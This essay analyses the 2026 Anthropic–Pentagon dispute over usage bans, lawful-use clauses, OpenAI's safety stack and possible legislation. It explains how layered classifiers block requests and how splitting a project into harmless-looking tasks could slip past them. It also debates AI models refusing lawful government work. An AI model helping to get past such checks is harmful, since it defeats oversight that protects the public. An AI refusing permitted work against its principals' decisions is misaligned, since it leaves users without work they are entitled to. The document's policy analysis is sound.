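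The government has a stronger case where a limit is vague. In April the appeals court noted that Anthropic and the Pentagon had recently disagreed about military uses that the Pentagon thought the existing policy permitted, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*. If a ban's scope is unclear at signing and the vendor interprets it, the Pentagon doesn't know what it has given up. A new interpretation during an operation could then work much like a veto, especially if the vendor can also cut off the service.

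The question about the Venezuela raid doesn't seem to have been an attempt at this. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that she saw no reason to be upset about a question, because the technology is new and "fails in unpredictable ways". To help a user safely, a vendor may need to know what the user is trying to do. The government's lawyers answered that the executive had questioned whether the use was proper. They took this as a sign of moral judgments that Anthropic might build into a later model. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

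The government's main argument became its fear about later models once it was clear that Anthropic couldn't interfere with those already in place. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer James Harlow argued that each new version gives the vendor another chance to add an undisclosed guardrail, and he cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example of what the Pentagon feared (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted the fear as reasonable when the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the two designations in September (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

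The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, though a test could miss a refusal that occurs only in rare conditions. But, as Anthropic's lawyer Michael Mongan replied at the hearing, every company's frontier models are opaque in this way. With a lawful-use clause, the Pentagon gets the vendor's permission for lawful uses but learns little about how the model will behave. OpenAI signed the clause but says it still controls its safety stack, which leaves it better placed to interrupt an operation than Anthropic was with Claude Gov. If the Pentagon wants dependability, it needs control over the running system, which the clause doesn't provide.

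### One customer, many sets of rules

Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the existing contracts. He says Anthropic's contained "25 pages of terms and conditions", including a ban on planning missile or bomb strikes, which is ordinary work for a military. He tried to think of every future situation that would need an exception, and concluded that nobody could do this for a department of three million people.

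The problem grows with the number of vendors. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven contains language models from several companies. An analyst could therefore face different restrictions depending on which model answered. In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) compares vendors' limits to the "national caveats" that governments placed on their troops in the international force in Afghanistan. As a planner in Kabul, he might have 2,500 soldiers in a district but only 100 whose governments allowed them to go on combat missions. A customer can't run large operations well under so many different restrictions, the argument goes, so it should set one standard and require every supplier to accept it. Hegseth's January memorandum set such a standard.

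However, the need for consistent rules doesn't determine what those rules should be. If the Pentagon had written Anthropic's two bans into every contract, its analysts would also have had one set of rules. The argument also applied better to the 25 pages than to the two bans that remained after Anthropic had dropped most of the others, because a large workforce can learn two bans if they are clear.

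The Pentagon could reply that if Anthropic got two exceptions, other vendors would want their own. If eight suppliers each had two different bans, an operation that used all eight would have to respect 16. That would be a serious burden for a system that passes work from one model to another, because any one ban could stop the whole process. If the models can replace one another, though, the Pentagon can send each task to a supplier that allows it, and the task is subject only to that supplier's bans. The argument is therefore strongest for integrated products such as Maven, and weaker for a menu of separate chatbots, where the bans would mostly be an inconvenience.

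Even a standard clause leaves some differences between vendors. Google reportedly gave up more control over its safety settings than OpenAI did, so one company's model might answer a lawful request that the other's would refuse.

### Laws that already bind officials

Michael also argued that the US already has "a robust set of laws about surveillance", along with years of Pentagon regulations on autonomy. A vendor's ban is redundant if the law already forbids the use, and otherwise it replaces the judgment of legislators and regulators with the company's. On this view, a lawful-use clause leaves the decision with officials who have to answer for it. Trump's June memorandum, for instance, makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for protecting civil liberties when they use AI. OpenAI relied on part of this reasoning when it defended its own surveillance terms.

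If the bans were redundant, however, the Pentagon would have lost very little by accepting them. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous operations, as Breaking Defense reported in February. A buyer can still have good reasons to keep an option it doesn't plan to use, because circumstances change and the next vendor may ask for more limits.

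But Michael's examples suggest that the Pentagon wanted some of what Anthropic refused. He told Pirate Wires that Golden Dome, a planned missile shield partly in space, would need automation because people couldn't find and hit a missile in 90 seconds. He also wrote to Amodei that the Pentagon sees no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). So an exception for missile defense probably wouldn't have settled the dispute.

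In the same emails, Amodei objected that US law permits some domestic surveillance. Michael has not really disputed this for data that the government buys. When asked about Amodei's fear that officials could combine such data into a picture of citizens' loyalties, he answered that AI companies also buy databases and scrape the internet, and asked why he couldn't do the same. His answer undercuts the claim that the law already forbids what Anthropic was worried about, though it may be a fair complaint about double standards.

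The accountability argument has a similar weakness. The June memorandum creates no right enforceable in court against the government or its officers. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, adds that courts have decided few national security cases and that plaintiffs struggle to bring them. Officials therefore answer mainly to their superiors and, through the president and Congress, to voters.

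A supporter of the clause can respond that a vendor's ban is no easier to enforce. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its ban inside classified systems, so the ban depended on the same officials' willingness to follow rules. Someone prepared to break a surveillance law is unlikely to obey a usage policy. This seems right, so the ban matters mostly for conscientious officials when the law permits a use or doesn't address it. The claim that the law already forbids the worst uses is also least reassuring in those cases.

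### The comparison with arms suppliers

Michael often compares AI models to military hardware. In an interview that CDR Salamander transcribed, he said that when the Pentagon buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the manufacturer doesn't decide where the Pentagon can fly it.

The comparison with an aircraft maker works well for the division of roles, since the maker doesn't choose targets and few people would want it to. The delivered Claude Gov model is also in some ways more like a finished aircraft than an online service, because a deployed Claude model doesn't change and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it.

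Arms suppliers can also turn down work. Google withdrew from Project Maven, the military program behind Palantir's toolkit, after employees protested in 2018, though it later returned to defense work. But Google declined a whole project, while Anthropic wanted to supply its product with conditions on its use, which is harder to reconcile with how the Pentagon buys aircraft.

Aircraft come with limits on speed and load, and Amodei defended his proposals in similar terms, saying they reflected how the models behave and where they fail. But an air force can decide to exceed the limits in a manual at its own risk, so the analogy supports a strong warning about autonomous weapons rather than a contractual ban. It supports the surveillance ban even less, because Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because of what a working system could do.

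The comparison fails on ownership and inspection. Toh and Mullins point out that the military largely rents access to AI, which leaves it with limited control over the models and data that guide its decisions. A lawful-use clause lets the Pentagon do more with a rented system but does not give it ownership. The government's lawyers also rejected the analogy when they defended the designation. Harlow told the July hearing that buying AI is not like buying a rifle, which the Pentagon can take apart and check against its specifications. When Judge Rita Lin asked whether a drone maker could also hide harmful software in a shipment, he answered that AI differs even from ordinary software because it is so large and opaque.

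The Pentagon could consistently want suppliers to have no say over its operations and also need to trust AI suppliers more than other suppliers. But if officials can't inspect a model as they would a rifle, they depend more on what its developer knows about how it fails. That gives them a reason to take the developer's warnings seriously, even if they keep the final decision.

### Private companies and foreign governments

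A private customer can't use the argument from democratic authority. Anthropic's general usage policy forbids tracking a person's location or communications without consent, as Breaking Defense noted. An employer might be able to track its staff lawfully in some places, but voters didn't choose the employer to make that decision, so Anthropic's refusal to help wouldn't take power from any elected official. The argument can apply to a defense contractor when it carries out the Pentagon's decisions.

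The practical arguments apply more easily to companies. A hospital that builds a model into its emergency department also needs to know that the model will keep working, and a bank with dozens of software suppliers would like the same terms from all of them. These are good reasons to negotiate for clear limits and early notice of changes, but they don't show that the law should be the only limit.

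The argument from authority also applies to democratic allies, whose governments answer to their own voters. Palantir licenses Maven to US allies as well as to the US military, and a British commander who uses it answers to the British government, which has even less influence over an American vendor than the Pentagon does. But British law may contain little about military AI, and elsewhere in Europe the EU's AI Act excludes defense entirely, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

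The premise fails when the customer is an authoritarian government, because its rulers write the law and voters can't remove them. A lawful-use clause would forbid almost nothing they wanted to do. A defender of the clause could say that the vendor's own elected government should set the limits for such customers. The US already does this for weapons. Under the Arms Export Control Act, it sells them to foreign governments, including allies, only for certain purposes, such as self-defense and internal security. Foreign buyers therefore can't rely on their own law alone, but the US government sets the limits, not the manufacturer.

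## The case for limits the vendor defines

Supporters of vendor-defined limits mostly accept that a government decides how it fights and spies. They argue that a company may attach conditions when it sells a general-purpose model, and that for some uses it should. Anthropic made this case in its emails to the Pentagon and then in court, where it had varied allies. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute signed the free-speech group FIRE's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

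These allies had different concerns. Trade associations were mainly worried about how the government treats its contractors, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported the surveillance ban but did not address weapons.

### What the developer knows about its model

A language model can give answers that its developers didn't intend, and the risk grows when the model acts with little human supervision. In autonomous warfare, a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. The developer is usually the first to see such failures, because it trains and tests the model and hears from many kinds of customers. Amodei cited this knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" in an email that the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted.

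Engineers at competing companies agreed, stating in their brief that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*. This is useful evidence because the signatories know their own employers' models and had no obvious commercial reason to help Anthropic. But if the whole field knows about a weakness, the vendor's knowledge is less special, because the Pentagon can learn about the weakness from several suppliers and from its own tests. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

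The developer also has only part of the relevant knowledge. It knows how the model tends to fail, while the Pentagon knows what the weapon would do, who would supervise it and what the alternative is. An error rate of one in a hundred would be terrible for a drone over a crowded city but might be acceptable for a system that shoots at incoming missiles when no human could react in time. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks, so it was badly placed to make such judgments.

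Anthropic replies that the customer isn't the only one at risk. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published the day before the Pentagon's deadline, that the company would not knowingly provide a product that endangers "America's warfighters and civilians". A customer can accept a risk to itself, but the civilians near a strike haven't agreed to it. The Pentagon could answer that commanders already weigh the risk to civilians for every weapon they use, under the laws of war. That seems right, but a commander who relies on an unfamiliar technology needs the developer's warning to judge the risk well.

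An argument based on reliability also holds only until the systems become reliable enough. Amodei wrote that frontier systems are not reliable enough "today", and that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. His statement did not include a test or error rate that would lift the ban. A vendor that relies on this argument should specify what result would lift its ban, and should test each new model against that standard. Otherwise the ban can remain after the systems become reliable enough, and the customer has no agreed way to show that they are.

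### Laws from a time when analysis was expensive

The argument about surveillance starts from US privacy law, which regulates mostly how the government obtains information and much less what it does with information it already has. This mattered less when analysis was slow, but AI makes analysis faster. One interviewee in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) said that the main constraint on surveillance used to be collection and "is now on analysis capabilities".

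*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed jointly with the Center for Democracy & Technology, details the gaps in privacy law. In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't protect some records that people share with third parties, such as banks and phone companies. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what the government can demand from certain communications and computing providers, but it doesn't cover data brokers, and agencies can simply buy records from them.

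The Supreme Court has started to adapt the law to new technology. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for seven days of a phone's past locations, partly because the government could compile a detailed record with little effort. That reasoning could extend to AI. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, has called the decision "narrow" and argued that it doesn't address data purchases. A Pentagon lawyer can therefore apply current law in good faith and approve a kind of analysis that nobody anticipated when the law was made.

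*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why the cost of surveillance matters. The government could always search messages for a dissident's name, but the dissident could avoid detection by not using it. A language model can interpret what messages mean, so it could read all of them and give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, which would once have taken an impossible number of analysts.

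The obvious objection is that Congress should fix the law. Amodei wrote that mass surveillance is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up", which assumes that lawmakers will agree with him once they consider the matter, but they might decide to allow some of it. A supporter can reply that Congress hasn't made that choice yet, and that a vendor's ban preserves something like the old practical limit until it does. This is a good argument for a temporary ban. If Congress explicitly authorized the surveillance, though, Anthropic could no longer appeal to outdated law and would have to rely on its other claim, that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values".

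ACLU and CDT also wanted guardrails, but they might well have put them in a different place than Anthropic did. They cite reporting that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and they wrote that this "invites important questions" about Anthropic's definition of mass surveillance. Such information may come from Section 702 of the act, which targets foreigners abroad but also sweeps in the communications of many Americans.

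### When the customer's lawyers change their minds

Even where the law restricts surveillance, the government can reinterpret it, sometimes in secret. One statute let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Government lawyers secretly interpreted "relevant" to cover the records of nearly every phone call in the United States, and the National Security Agency collected them for almost a decade. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agency also ran a warrantless wiretapping program called StellarWind, based on secret Justice Department opinions that lawyers widely rejected once they became public.

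If an AI vendor had supplied the phone-records program under a lawful-use clause, the government's legal opinion would at first have settled whether the use was allowed, and the vendor would have had little basis to object. A contract that banned mass surveillance of Americans would have prohibited the program however the lawyers interpreted "relevant."

The same argument applies to weapons. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define "appropriate", which the US government has described as a flexible term. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the institution that decides what is appropriate also wants to use the weapon.

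However, lawyers can interpret a contract's terms too loosely as well. ACLU and CDT's other examples include "targeted", "incidental" and "inadvertent", which officials have used to describe programs that took in large amounts of Americans' data. "Mass surveillance" is no more precise than these. An official might call a search of 50 million people's records "targeted" because its purpose was to find a few hundred suspects. With a contract, the vendor can dispute that interpretation, whereas a secret legal memo may have no outside reader. That advantage disappears if the vendor never learns about the use.

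### The freedom to decline

A commentary in Lawfare, a national-security law publication, argues that a company is entitled to decide for which uses it sells its product, and that a government that dislikes those limits can use another product. This argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is right about weapons or surveillance. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) similarly states that if the company and the Pentagon can't agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together".

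People seem to accept a vendor's freedom to set limits easily when they like the result. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue when it cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Few people in Washington would argue that it should have kept selling to them for every purpose Chinese law allows.

But a vendor with the right to refuse a use can still refuse unwisely, and critics think this refusal gives a private company too much power. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael accused Amodei of wanting "to try to personally control the US Military". Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic's two exceptions concern only "high-level usage areas". Ruling out a whole category of use is still a policy decision, though, and its effect depends on how many vendors make the same one.

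The night before the Pentagon's deadline, employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter supporting Amodei. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies and get theirs to agree to what Anthropic had refused. If every leading developer had then adopted Anthropic's two bans, the Pentagon would have had nowhere else to buy a comparable model, and supporters of vendor-defined limits could no longer have told it to use another supplier.

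If only one vendor has a limit, the customer can go to a competitor, so the limit protects very few people. If every vendor has the same limit, it protects many more people but starts to work like a law that nobody voted for. Supporters can point out that Congress could still override the companies by statute, so the public would keep the last word. Even so, the argument that a vendor should be free to decline is most convincing when the customer can go elsewhere, and in that case declining has little effect.

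### Commercial custom and overly broad rules

Vendors also argue that usage limits are a normal part of selling software. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to individuals, businesses, developers and people who use other companies' products that include Claude. On this view, the Pentagon was asking for an exemption from limits that other customers accept.

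Federal purchasing law gives some support to vendor-defined limits. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) explains that since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy commercially available technology as far as practicable. Such purchases normally use the seller's commercial terms, plus clauses that the law requires or that fit standard commercial practice. The trade associations argue that this approach lets the government buy quickly and cheaply, and that long negotiations over terms would harm their members.

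This shows that the government often accepts vendors' terms, but not that it has to accept every term. An agency that dislikes one can negotiate or buy something else. The brief's main complaint is that the Pentagon turned a disagreement over terms into a finding about national security, and someone could agree with that and still think Anthropic's limits were a mistake.

Standard policies can also be too broad for specialized work. In September 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* reported that Anthropic's policy restricted "domestic surveillance" without defining the term for law enforcement, which had caused problems for some government contractors. A contractor that wanted to help detectives search lawfully recorded phone calls would have struggled to tell whether the policy allowed this. OpenAI's policy at the time banned "unauthorized monitoring of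 individuals", which implied that legally authorized monitoring was allowed.

OpenAI's version is easier for a police contractor to follow, but mainly because the word "unauthorized" makes what is allowed depend on the law. A vendor can narrow a ban by describing the forbidden activity more carefully, or it can exempt whatever the law authorizes. The exemption is simpler to write, but it more or less turns the ban into a lawful-use clause for that subject.

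Anthropic's weapons ban had a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten supports limits on autonomous weapons but describes some fully autonomous systems as clearly appropriate today, such as certain missile defenses on Navy ships. In the released emails, The Next Web reported, Michael called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable". Still, Anthropic's concessions during the talks suggest that a vendor can tailor its rules when a large customer explains the problem.

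### Vendors change their own rules

A vendor can weaken or remove the limits it sets. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, though it kept a general rule against using its services to harm people or develop weapons. In February 2025, Google revised its 2018 AI principles, dropping its pledges not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It explained the revision partly by citing the global competition for leadership in AI.

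The changes in 2026 were more mixed. Anthropic and Google made concessions to the Pentagon, while OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms on 2 March. In its latest general usage policy, which took effect on 12 November, Anthropic reserves the right to update the rules as its technology and the risks change.

For military customers, most of the changes have removed limits. It's hard to know how much of this was due to money, since the companies may also have become more convinced that democracies need military AI. Anthropic, the main counterexample, kept its two bans even though the Pentagon canceled its 2025 award. This is evidence that a vendor can keep a limit under pressure, but it comes from one company over less than a year.

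If a limit is written into a negotiated contract, the vendor may be unable to loosen it alone, but the vendor and the customer can still loosen it together. The people whom a surveillance ban protects aren't parties to the contract, so nobody has to consult them or even tell them about a change. OpenAI's change of 2 March suggests that public pressure can help, but the public could object only because OpenAI had published some of the wording.

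### "Not reliable enough" and "should not be done"

A vendor may refuse a use because its model would do the job badly, or because it thinks nobody should do the job even with a perfect model. People often treat these two reasons as one. The engineers' brief uses both in a single sentence, claiming that AI can't reliably handle lethal targeting and that AI systems "should not be available for domestic mass surveillance of the American people".

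Tests can support or undermine a limit based on a model's reliability, and that limit should weaken as models improve. No test can settle whether a moral limit is justified, and such a limit can become more important as models improve. For example, a model that reads people's messages accurately is much more useful for finding dissidents than one that constantly misreads them.

Anthropic didn't always separate the two. Its April brief says that Claude was not safe for either use, but the reason it gives for surveillance is that legal frameworks don't account for what AI can do with large amounts of data. That is a problem with the law that a better model wouldn't solve. Anthropic also had a reliability concern about surveillance, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", but this wasn't its main objection.

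The ACLU and CDT report that US police have wrongfully arrested at least 12 people after face recognition software misidentified them. More accurate software would prevent some of these arrests, but it would also make it easier to follow people to a protest or a clinic.

Anthropic's first reason for its ban on autonomous weapons was reliability, but there is also a moral argument. Astral Codex Ten argues that human soldiers limit what a would-be dictator can do, because they may refuse an order to fire on protesters or join a coup. A robotic force that always obeys would remove this check, and making it more reliable would increase the danger. This argument for the ban would therefore still apply if Claude passed every targeting test, while the reliability argument would not. The post treats the moral argument as the more important reason to keep humans involved. Amodei came close to it when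 he wrote that such weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today".

The distinction matters because a vendor's authority differs in the two cases. Anthropic knows more than almost anyone about how Claude fails, so the Pentagon has good reason to listen to it about those failures. Anthropic has no comparable expertise on how much surveillance a democracy should allow. On that question, it can say, as it told the district court, that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and it can decline to sell.

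For a limit based on the model's reliability, a contract could specify a test, a passing score and a review date, so that the customer knows how to get the limit lifted. A limit based on moral objections needs a precise definition instead, and the vendor should announce it before the customer builds its operations around the model.

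## Two other answers: safeguards the vendor runs, and limits set by statute

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued mostly about what a contract should forbid. OpenAI thinks a vendor can accept the lawful-use clause and still protect its red lines, mainly through technical controls run by the vendor. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks Congress and the courts, rather than contracts, should settle the rules for military surveillance and autonomous weapons.

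### How OpenAI's controls could stop a lawful use

OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its cloud-based safety stack, places cleared staff with the Pentagon, and says it will not supply models with "guardrails off" or without safety training. It criticizes other labs for loosening their models' guardrails for national-security work and relying mainly on usage policies, a description that fits Claude Gov fairly well.

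Consider again the analyst who wants to combine lawfully obtained records into profiles of several million Americans. Suppose the Pentagon's lawyers have decided that the work is legal and that the contract's surveillance ban doesn't cover it. The contract no longer stops the analyst, but the request still has to pass through OpenAI's software. OpenAI hasn't published the design of its safety stack, but such systems usually work in roughly the same order:

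1. A classifier, often a smaller model trained to recognize certain kinds of request, checks the prompt and can block it.
2. If the prompt gets through, the main model may decline because of its training.
3. Another classifier can check the answer before the analyst receives it.
4. If all of these fail, OpenAI's staff may notice the project and update the classifiers, so that the next such request fails.

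Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov once it was deployed, so it could not do anything like the fourth step. Tillipman writes that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's deal. It can block a use as it happens, whereas a contractor's legal remedies may take months or years.

But a classifier mostly evaluates text, and the same text can serve different purposes. The analyst could ask the model to write a program that merges two databases, then run it on the Pentagon's own computers. The request need not mention surveillance, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block much ordinary work. The safety stack is therefore probably better at stopping crude requests than at stopping an organization that divides a large project into harmless-looking tasks.

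If OpenAI can tighten a filter whenever it likes, it can also loosen one, and outsiders would not necessarily find out. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal, so Altman was in effect asking the public to trust him.

### Does cloud deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons need "edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the device itself. Many such weapons do need it, because an enemy can jam a drone's connection and a large model in a distant data center may respond too slowly to steer it. According to The Intercept, the New York Times in August described fully autonomous drones that use machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips, which are presumably on board.

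However, a weapon is autonomous if no human makes the targeting decision, wherever the computer is. A model in a data center could choose a target and send the coordinates to a drone whose own software only flies there. If nobody reviews the choice, the system is autonomous even though OpenAI's model runs only in the cloud. Missile defense is an even harder case for OpenAI's claim, because fixed defenses can have reliable links to a command center. In Emil Michael's example of a missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, a remote model might well have enough time.

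Language models already contribute to targeting without running on the weapons. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn June declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. According to the declaration, the government version of xAI's Grok contributed to work in Palantir's Maven that helped the military fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in four days of the Iran war. This suggests that human approval may be the main difference between this kind of system and an autonomous one, though it doesn't show that any strike was autonomous.

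That approval can involve little scrutiny. The figures in the declaration average about one target every three minutes, although many people may have been reviewing targets at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. With less than five seconds, it argues, the operator "can collapse into a rubber-stamping function", as Axios reported in April.

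So OpenAI's claim is too strong. Running the model only in the cloud makes it hard to put inside a drone, and it lets OpenAI's filters check requests that come from elsewhere in a weapons system. Whether the model directs a weapon then depends on those filters and on the Pentagon's procedures. Cloud deployment gives no comparable protection against surveillance, because an analyst can search records with a remote model. OpenAI doesn't list cloud deployment among its reasons for confidence that the deal rules out mass surveillance.

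### When the safety stack blocks a lawful request

Tillipman asks which term controls if the safety stack blocks something that the lawful-use clause permits. OpenAI's best answer is probably that the two don't conflict. A rental agreement that lets a driver use a car for any lawful purpose doesn't guarantee that the car can tow a boat. Similarly, the Pentagon may ask the model for anything lawful, but OpenAI hasn't promised that the model will always comply.

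That answer would be stronger if OpenAI had published a contract term that supports it. The phrase "full discretion" comes from the company's own description of the deal, and the contract language it quotes doesn't mention the safety stack. Such a term could be in the redacted "System Oversight" section.

The administration's policies favor the opposite answer. Tillipman reads Hegseth's January order to use models free of usage constraints as covering technical controls too. Trump's June memorandum is meant to stop companies from disabling or degrading AI that missions depend on, and OpenAI's ability to update its filter at will seems to give it some of that power. Neither document changes contracts already signed, but both affect what officials will demand in future ones.

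Google's reported duty to adjust its safety settings on request is closer to what the administration wants. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized the deal publicly and wrote that Google "can't veto usage".

Altman's remarks to OpenAI's staff in March suggest he didn't see the safety stack as a firm right either. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told them. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas. He hoped having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

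If Altman is right, the safety stack lasts only as long as the Pentagon thinks OpenAI's models are worth the annoyance. The Pentagon can send a blocked request to another company's model without arguing over the contract, and since May it has had several to choose from. OpenAI would still have kept its technology out of the project, which was part of what Anthropic wanted too, but the project would go ahead.

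### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also tried to deal with refusals in the contract. The papers released in September included an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, labeled P00003. It required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". Both sides signed a separate document on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day, according to The Intercept.

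OpenAI maintains that this was a draft and that the Pentagon took the phrase out before the two sides signed.

There are some reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts and had told the Pentagon to exclude drafts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the text was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, but gave no date. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide in Michael's office, promised a full explanation and then stopped answering.

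The Pentagon eventually said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract. That could be true even if P00003 had contained the phrase, because a later amendment might have replaced it. OpenAI's denial is broader, since the company says it "never agreed" to such language. The 27 February contract has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted everything under it.

A mistaken release is plausible among more than 400 pages, and a flat denial would be risky for OpenAI because a lawsuit might still produce the final text. But The Intercept reported that neither side had given it that text, so the public can't tell which account is right.

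According to OpenAI, though, the Pentagon asked for the phrase. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant something milder. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritize drone strikes, so any model for military targeting would have to refuse less. But the document doesn't specify which refusals OpenAI should remove, so if the phrase had stayed in, the Pentagon could have complained about any refusal, including one that protected a red line.

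### The argument for legislation

Tillipman calls the present system "regulation by contract" and thinks it is badly inadequate. A contract binds only its signatories. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would have covered Claude and no other model, whereas a statute could bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including one it built itself. Congress also debates statutes in public, and they stay in force until it changes them. OpenAI's surveillance terms, by contrast, changed within days of a user boycott, and Altman announced the change on social media.

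Rosen similarly argues that contracts can't replace proper governance of military AI. She points out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, is only internal policy, and that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. A vendor and a government can easily leave out protections for people whom neither represents. Congress might leave them out too, since foreigners don't vote in US elections.

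Legislation would address the main complaint of each side in the Anthropic dispute. Michael objected that a private company was adding rules Congress had not passed, an objection that wouldn't apply to a statutory ban. Amodei objected that the law had fallen behind the technology, and a new statute could update it. A statutory ban would also narrow every lawful-use clause without renegotiation, because the banned use would no longer be lawful. It would affect OpenAI's weapons terms especially directly, since they already depend on what law or policy requires.

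One objection is that Congress is too slow. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that new frontier models appear many times a year. They also worry that detailed rules could become too rigid or outdated, and suggest that the rules could expire after a year or two so that Congress has to revisit them. This objection is stronger against technical standards than against simple prohibitions, since a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon doesn't become obsolete when a better model comes out.

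The executive branch can move faster. In June, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09. But critics don't want to rely on the directive, since the officials who want to use a weapon can quickly relax the rule that governs it.

Secrecy is a harder problem because Congress can't write good rules for uses it doesn't know about, and voters can't see whether the Pentagon follows them. Lawmakers have dealt with part of this by requiring reports. The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and must report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 act also requires it to notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must be unclassified and explain the reason for the waiver, though the Pentagon can put sensitive details in a classified annex. Basumallik and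 colleagues suggest also requiring an update when a waiver lasts longer than the Pentagon expected.

Statutes need interpretation as well. In the phone-records program, the government secretly interpreted the word "relevant" in a statute. If Congress copied the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive into law, Pentagon lawyers would still be the first to interpret it. A statute therefore helps only if Congress defines its terms better than the contracts did, or gives someone outside the Pentagon a way to check the interpretation.

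Someone also has to carry out the law. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April, but gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. At the end of June there was no public sign that the committee existed, although the Pentagon didn't have to announce it. According to Tech Policy Press, Congress has also told the heads of intelligence agencies to track the "lawfulness" of the AI they use, which leaves each agency to assess itself.

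### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act is the closest to Anthropic's two bans. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: launching or detonating nuclear weapons, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the autonomous weapons ban in "extraordinary circumstances", but only if the system made no more errors than trained human operators. Amodei's public statement on autonomous weapons included no such test.

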